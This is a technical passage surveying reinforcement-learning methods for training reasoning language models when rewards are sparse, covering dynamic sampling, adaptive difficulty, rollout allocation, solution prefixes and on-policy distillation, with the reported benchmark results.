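The simplest remedy is to drop groups in which every rollout earns the same reward. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls this *dynamic sampling*. The trainer keeps a group only if

0 < number of correct rollouts < G

and generates new groups until the batch is full. A full batch had 512 problems with 16 rollouts each. The developers added dynamic sampling to a recipe that already included four other changes to GRPO, and the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 42% to 50%.

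Uniform groups produce no update of their own, but they shrink the overall update because the trainer averages over the batch. If 24 of 48 groups are uniform, averaging over all 48 gives an update half as large as averaging over the other 24. The size of the update therefore varies with the number of uniform groups. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, drop these groups without replacing them and average over the rest. They also permanently remove from training any problem that the policy has solved at least 90% of the time.

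In short runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, both changes raised the level at which accuracy seemed likely to settle. Khatri and colleagues then took their finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most reversals slowed training but hardly changed the final level. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports no gain in accuracy from dynamic sampling with groups of eight. It suggests that the method can remove a problem's correct answers and leave only worse ones to compare, but *DAPO*'s rule removes whole groups, so this can't explain the result under that rule.

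Filtering needs only the pass-or-fail check and compute for the discarded rollouts. But it always removes problems that the policy never solves, and usually removes those it rarely solves. Suppose the policy solves half of its problems with probability 0.5 and the other half with probability 0.01. With groups of 16, nearly every group from the easier half survives, compared with 15% from the harder half, so 87% of the surviving groups come from the easier problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes filtering for biasing training towards problems of medium difficulty. Ordinary GRPO already has this bias, because groups whose rollouts all pass or all fail produce no update, and filtering doesn't correct it.

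### Raising the difficulty as the model improves

Training problems can get harder as the policy improves, much as an opponent in self-play improves along with the program. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) does this for reasoning with programs that generate problems at any chosen level of difficulty. In a sorting task, for example, a higher level means a longer list. Training starts at the lowest level. Once the policy solves at least 90% of the problems at the current highest level, the trainer adds the next level, and it eventually drops the easiest ones.

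To test the idea, Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting and on multiplication, with either adaptive or fixed difficulty levels. When the fixed range covered only levels 0 and 1, the model mastered both levels and every group became uniform. When the range ran from 0 to 100, few problems were at a suitable level. Adaptive difficulty kept the share of useful groups highest and gave better results on 50 other types of problem.

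The right range of difficulty differs between tasks, so a fixed range is hard to choose by hand. When Zeng and colleagues trained on 256 types of problem together, the highest difficulty level reached after 400 steps varied from 0 to 12. A fixed range of 0 to 20 included all of these levels but still produced worse models.

In a larger experiment, Zeng and colleagues used 400 types of problem to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original data. Its average score on six benchmarks rose by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours, while 3,600 GPU-hours of further training on the original data added 0.49 points. The two runs differed in their problems as well as in how the trainer selected them, so adaptive difficulty may explain only part of the gain.

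The method requires a generator with adjustable difficulty and a program that can check any answer. Zeng and colleagues built all 400 of theirs by hand, after finding that language models had trouble designing reliable ones. Some tasks are easy to generate this way. For example, a program can pick a function, differentiate it and give the model the derivative to integrate. It is less clear how to do the same for research-level proofs. The model must also be able to solve some problems at the easiest level, and for some of the 256 task types it was still at level 0 after 400 training steps.

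### More attempts at the hardest problems

A developer who wants the policy to learn a particular hard problem can sample more rollouts for it. If the policy succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has about a 15% chance of containing a success, and a group of 128 has about a 72% chance (1 − 0.99¹²⁸). Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Knapsack RL* that, at this success rate, it takes 100 rollouts on average to get a group with both successes and failures, and 229 to have a 90% chance of one.

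*Knapsack RL* gives hard problems larger groups by taking rollouts away from problems that don't need them. Suppose a batch has nine problems, and the policy always solves eight of them but solves the ninth only 1% of the time. With 16 rollouts per problem, the batch has a 15% chance of producing any update. Giving the eight easy problems two rollouts each leaves 128 for the hard one, which raises the chance to 72% with the same total number of rollouts.

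More generally, the trainer rates the value of giving N rollouts to a problem with success rate p as

(1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ) · p(1 − p)²

The value of a problem's rollouts is the product of two factors. The first is the chance that the group of rollouts will be useful. The second estimates how much an update would raise the problem's success rate, and is largest when the current rate p is 1/3. The trainer then finds the allocation with the highest total value for a fixed number of rollouts. In practice, it gave some problems as many as 93 rollouts, while ordinary GRPO would give every problem eight.

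For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the average benchmark score from 45.2 to 47.5, in a run of about 1,400 GPU-hours. It helped less with the hardest problems. The model still failed every attempt at 3,596 of the 17,917 training problems, compared with 3,793 under ordinary GRPO.

The trainer estimates each problem's success rate from the previous pass through the data. A policy with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails all eight rollouts 92% of the time, so the trainer usually records a success rate of zero. The allocation formula then assigns no value to the problem, so the problem gets only the rollouts left over from others. Extra rollouts don't help if the policy's true chance is zero.

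### Starting partway through a solution

A trainer can make a hard problem easier by supplying the opening of a correct solution, called a *prefix*, and letting the policy finish it. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the policy gets each one right 40% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. It solves the whole problem about once in 9,500 attempts, so with 16 rollouts per group, only about one group in 600 is useful. If the trainer supplies the first eight steps, the chance of success is 0.4², or 16%, and 94% of groups are useful. Once the policy has mastered the last two steps, the trainer can shorten the prefix to six, and the chance of success starts at 16% again. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) describes an earlier method, R3, that moves the starting point backwards in this way.

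The reward is still binary, but the trainer needs a correct solution as well as the answer used in an ordinary check. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained these solutions from the model itself. They chose 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed in all of 512 attempts, and kept sampling until it solved each one. They then cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and trained on the resulting 3,000 partly solved problems along with the 1,000 originals.

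The strongest alternative was to train the model to imitate the same solutions before ordinary reinforcement learning. Starting from prefixes reached the same accuracy on the training problems with about half the compute, including the compute used to find the solutions. With equal compute, it also scored 12 points higher on the 2025 AIME.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, used solutions written by people. For each problem, they looked for the shortest prefix from which the original model succeeded at least once. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on equal numbers of original and prefixed problems, and then tested it on the original ones without any help:

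| Training problems | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard, with and without prefixes | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard, plus 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| Hard, with and without prefixes, plus 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Ordinary training on the hard problems already helped a good deal, although Qu and colleagues had selected problems that the model failed to solve in 128 attempts. Adding easy problems made the results much worse. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, in which training concentrates on problems that already earn rewards while progress on the others stalls. This doesn't contradict the results from *RLVE*, because its levels are built so that each harder problem includes the skills of the easier ones, whereas the easy problems in *POPE* often had little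 to do with the hard ones.

The accuracies in the table are for problems used in training. On new problems, prefixes raised the score for a single attempt from 49.6% to 53.1% on the 2025 AIME and from 31.0% to 37.8% on HMMT, a harder competition. With 16 attempts, the gains were 1.2 points on the AIME and 3.7 points on HMMT, well below the 9.6 points on the training problems.

Seeing part of a solution can also hurt. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) compares 64 attempts at each problem with and without the first 80% of a human solution. The model solved 5.85% of the problems only with this help and 3.61% only without it. Chance explains some of both figures, since a model that rarely solves a problem can easily fail all 64 attempts. Some developers have a language model turn the solution into hints instead, but this requires generating more text and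 can introduce errors. Qu and colleagues add that a prefix may not be enough if the model lacks the knowledge to continue from it.

### Removing the help

The policy has to learn to write the opening of a solution, since nobody will supply one when the model is in use. Trainers normally don't update the policy on the prefix tokens, because it didn't choose them. A policy trained only from late starting points could therefore become very good at completing partial solutions and still be unable to solve a problem from the start.

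Setlur and colleagues prove that a policy with the best possible score on their mixture of shortened and original problems also has the best possible score on the originals, provided that a single policy could have written all the supplied solutions. Like the theorem on reward shaping, this result guarantees nothing about imperfect policies.

When Setlur and colleagues trained only on prefixed problems, the policy also improved on the originals, though this took much longer if all the prefixes were very long. The policy did more than copy the prefixes. On one problem, it at first used the theorem named in most of the prefixes nearly 90% of the time, but during training it shifted towards a theorem it had rarely used.

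Qu and colleagues suspected that skills learned on problems with a prefix carry over to problems without one because a reasoning model often revisits earlier steps. While finishing a solution whose opening it was given, the model may rework that opening and so practise something close to the original problem. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or rephrase any of the prefix. It then solved more problems with a prefix and fewer without one, as their explanation predicts.

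Beliaev removes the help on a schedule. For most of the run, the trainer adjusts the length of the prefixes to keep the success rate near 50%, where rewards within a group vary most. Over roughly the last fifth of the run, it reduces the maximum prefix length to zero. With equal training compute, a 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 2.1 times as many new problems from the same collection as one trained with GRPO, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 1.6 times as many. The compute totals leave out about 37,000 rollouts that the method uses beforehand to measure difficulty.

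*Off-Context GRPO* (2026) describes another method. The policy is given a prefix and writes its own complete solution, but the trainer updates it as if it had been given only the original problem. This trains the opening directly. To correct for the mismatch, the trainer weights the update by the text's probability without the prefix divided by its probability with the prefix. If an opening has a probability of 0.5 with the prefix and 0.005 without it, the weight is 0.01, so the correction shrinks the update most for the steps that the policy most needs to learn.

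A success rate of 50% isn't necessarily the best target. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, want the finished solution to resemble one that the policy would write unaided. They show that, apart from a small bounded term, the best prefix maximizes

d · S

where d is the chance that the policy finishes correctly in its own way, and S is the negative log-probability of the rest of the supplied solution. S measures how much unfamiliar text the policy gets to replace with its own. Suppose a short prefix gives d = 0.05 and S = 150, a medium one 0.4 and 100, and a long one 0.95 and 20. The products are 7.5, 40 and 19, so the medium prefix is best, although the long one succeeds more than twice as often.

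In their experiments with this method, Qwen3-4B solved 67.3% of benchmark problems at least once in 12 attempts and Qwen3-8B solved 70.0%, higher than with any other method compared. Accuracy per attempt was slightly lower than with the best alternative.

### A teacher's score for every token

*On-policy distillation* doesn't require any attempt to succeed. The policy, here called the student, writes a rollout, and a second model, the teacher, reads it. For each token yₜ that the student wrote after the text sₜ, the trainer calculates

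log λₜ = log π_T(yₜ | sₜ) − log π(yₜ | sₜ)

where π_T is the teacher's probability for the token and π is the student's. The trainer uses this number as the token's reward. Suppose the student writes "so" with probability 0.8 and "but" with probability 0.2, while the teacher would write them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. The token "so" then gets log(0.4/0.8), or −0.69, and "but" gets log(0.6/0.2), or +1.10. The update makes "but" more likely, and the pressure disappears once the two models agree.

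A failed solution of 10,000 tokens therefore yields 10,000 scores. Unlike ordinary imitation, the method also trains the student on its own text, including its mistakes.

The developer needs access to the token probabilities of a teacher that is better at the task. The student learns to agree with the teacher even when the teacher is wrong. If the teacher confidently prefers a wrong formula, the student gets a positive score for using it and a negative score for using the correct one. Qu and colleagues note that the teacher's ability limits methods of this kind. Adding the binary reward can correct a teacher's error on problems that the student sometimes solves, but when every attempt fails, the binary reward has no effect and the error remains.

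In variants from 2026, the model acts as its own teacher. The trainer puts the correct answer in the prompt and has the same model score the rollout again. If a step has a probability of 0.30 without the answer and 0.45 with it, its score is log(0.45/0.30), or about +0.41. This requires one extra pass over each rollout but no second model. For code, the trainer can instead add the failed program's error message, which should lower the probability of the tokens that caused the error.

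Self-teaching works only if the model can use the information it is given. A model told that the answer is 42 may still have no idea how to reach it, and so may give good and bad steps similar scores. It may also favour text that merely mentions the answer. Similarly, an error message can show where a program crashed without revealing a better algorithm.

*OPPO*, by Li and colleagues, builds on these scores. Its authors object that distillation treats each token in isolation, whatever the rest of the solution shows about the chance of success. They add up the scores to estimate that chance, V, and give each token a credit of roughly

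V(1 − V) · log λₜ

In tests with Qwen3 and Phi models, *OPPO* beat GRPO, *DAPO* and a self-distillation method by up to 6.0 points on AMC23 and 5.2 on the 2024 AIME, again with one extra pass per rollout. These are the largest gains across seven benchmarks, and 6 points on AMC23 is between two and three problems. The gains also include the effect of Li and colleagues' additions, so they don't show how well plain distillation works.

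The additions also make the method less useful for problems that the policy almost never solves. The factor V(1 − V) is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50%, but only about 0.01 when it is 1%. Plain distillation keeps its full signal on such problems, but it relies on the teacher's judgement alone to move the policy in the right direction.
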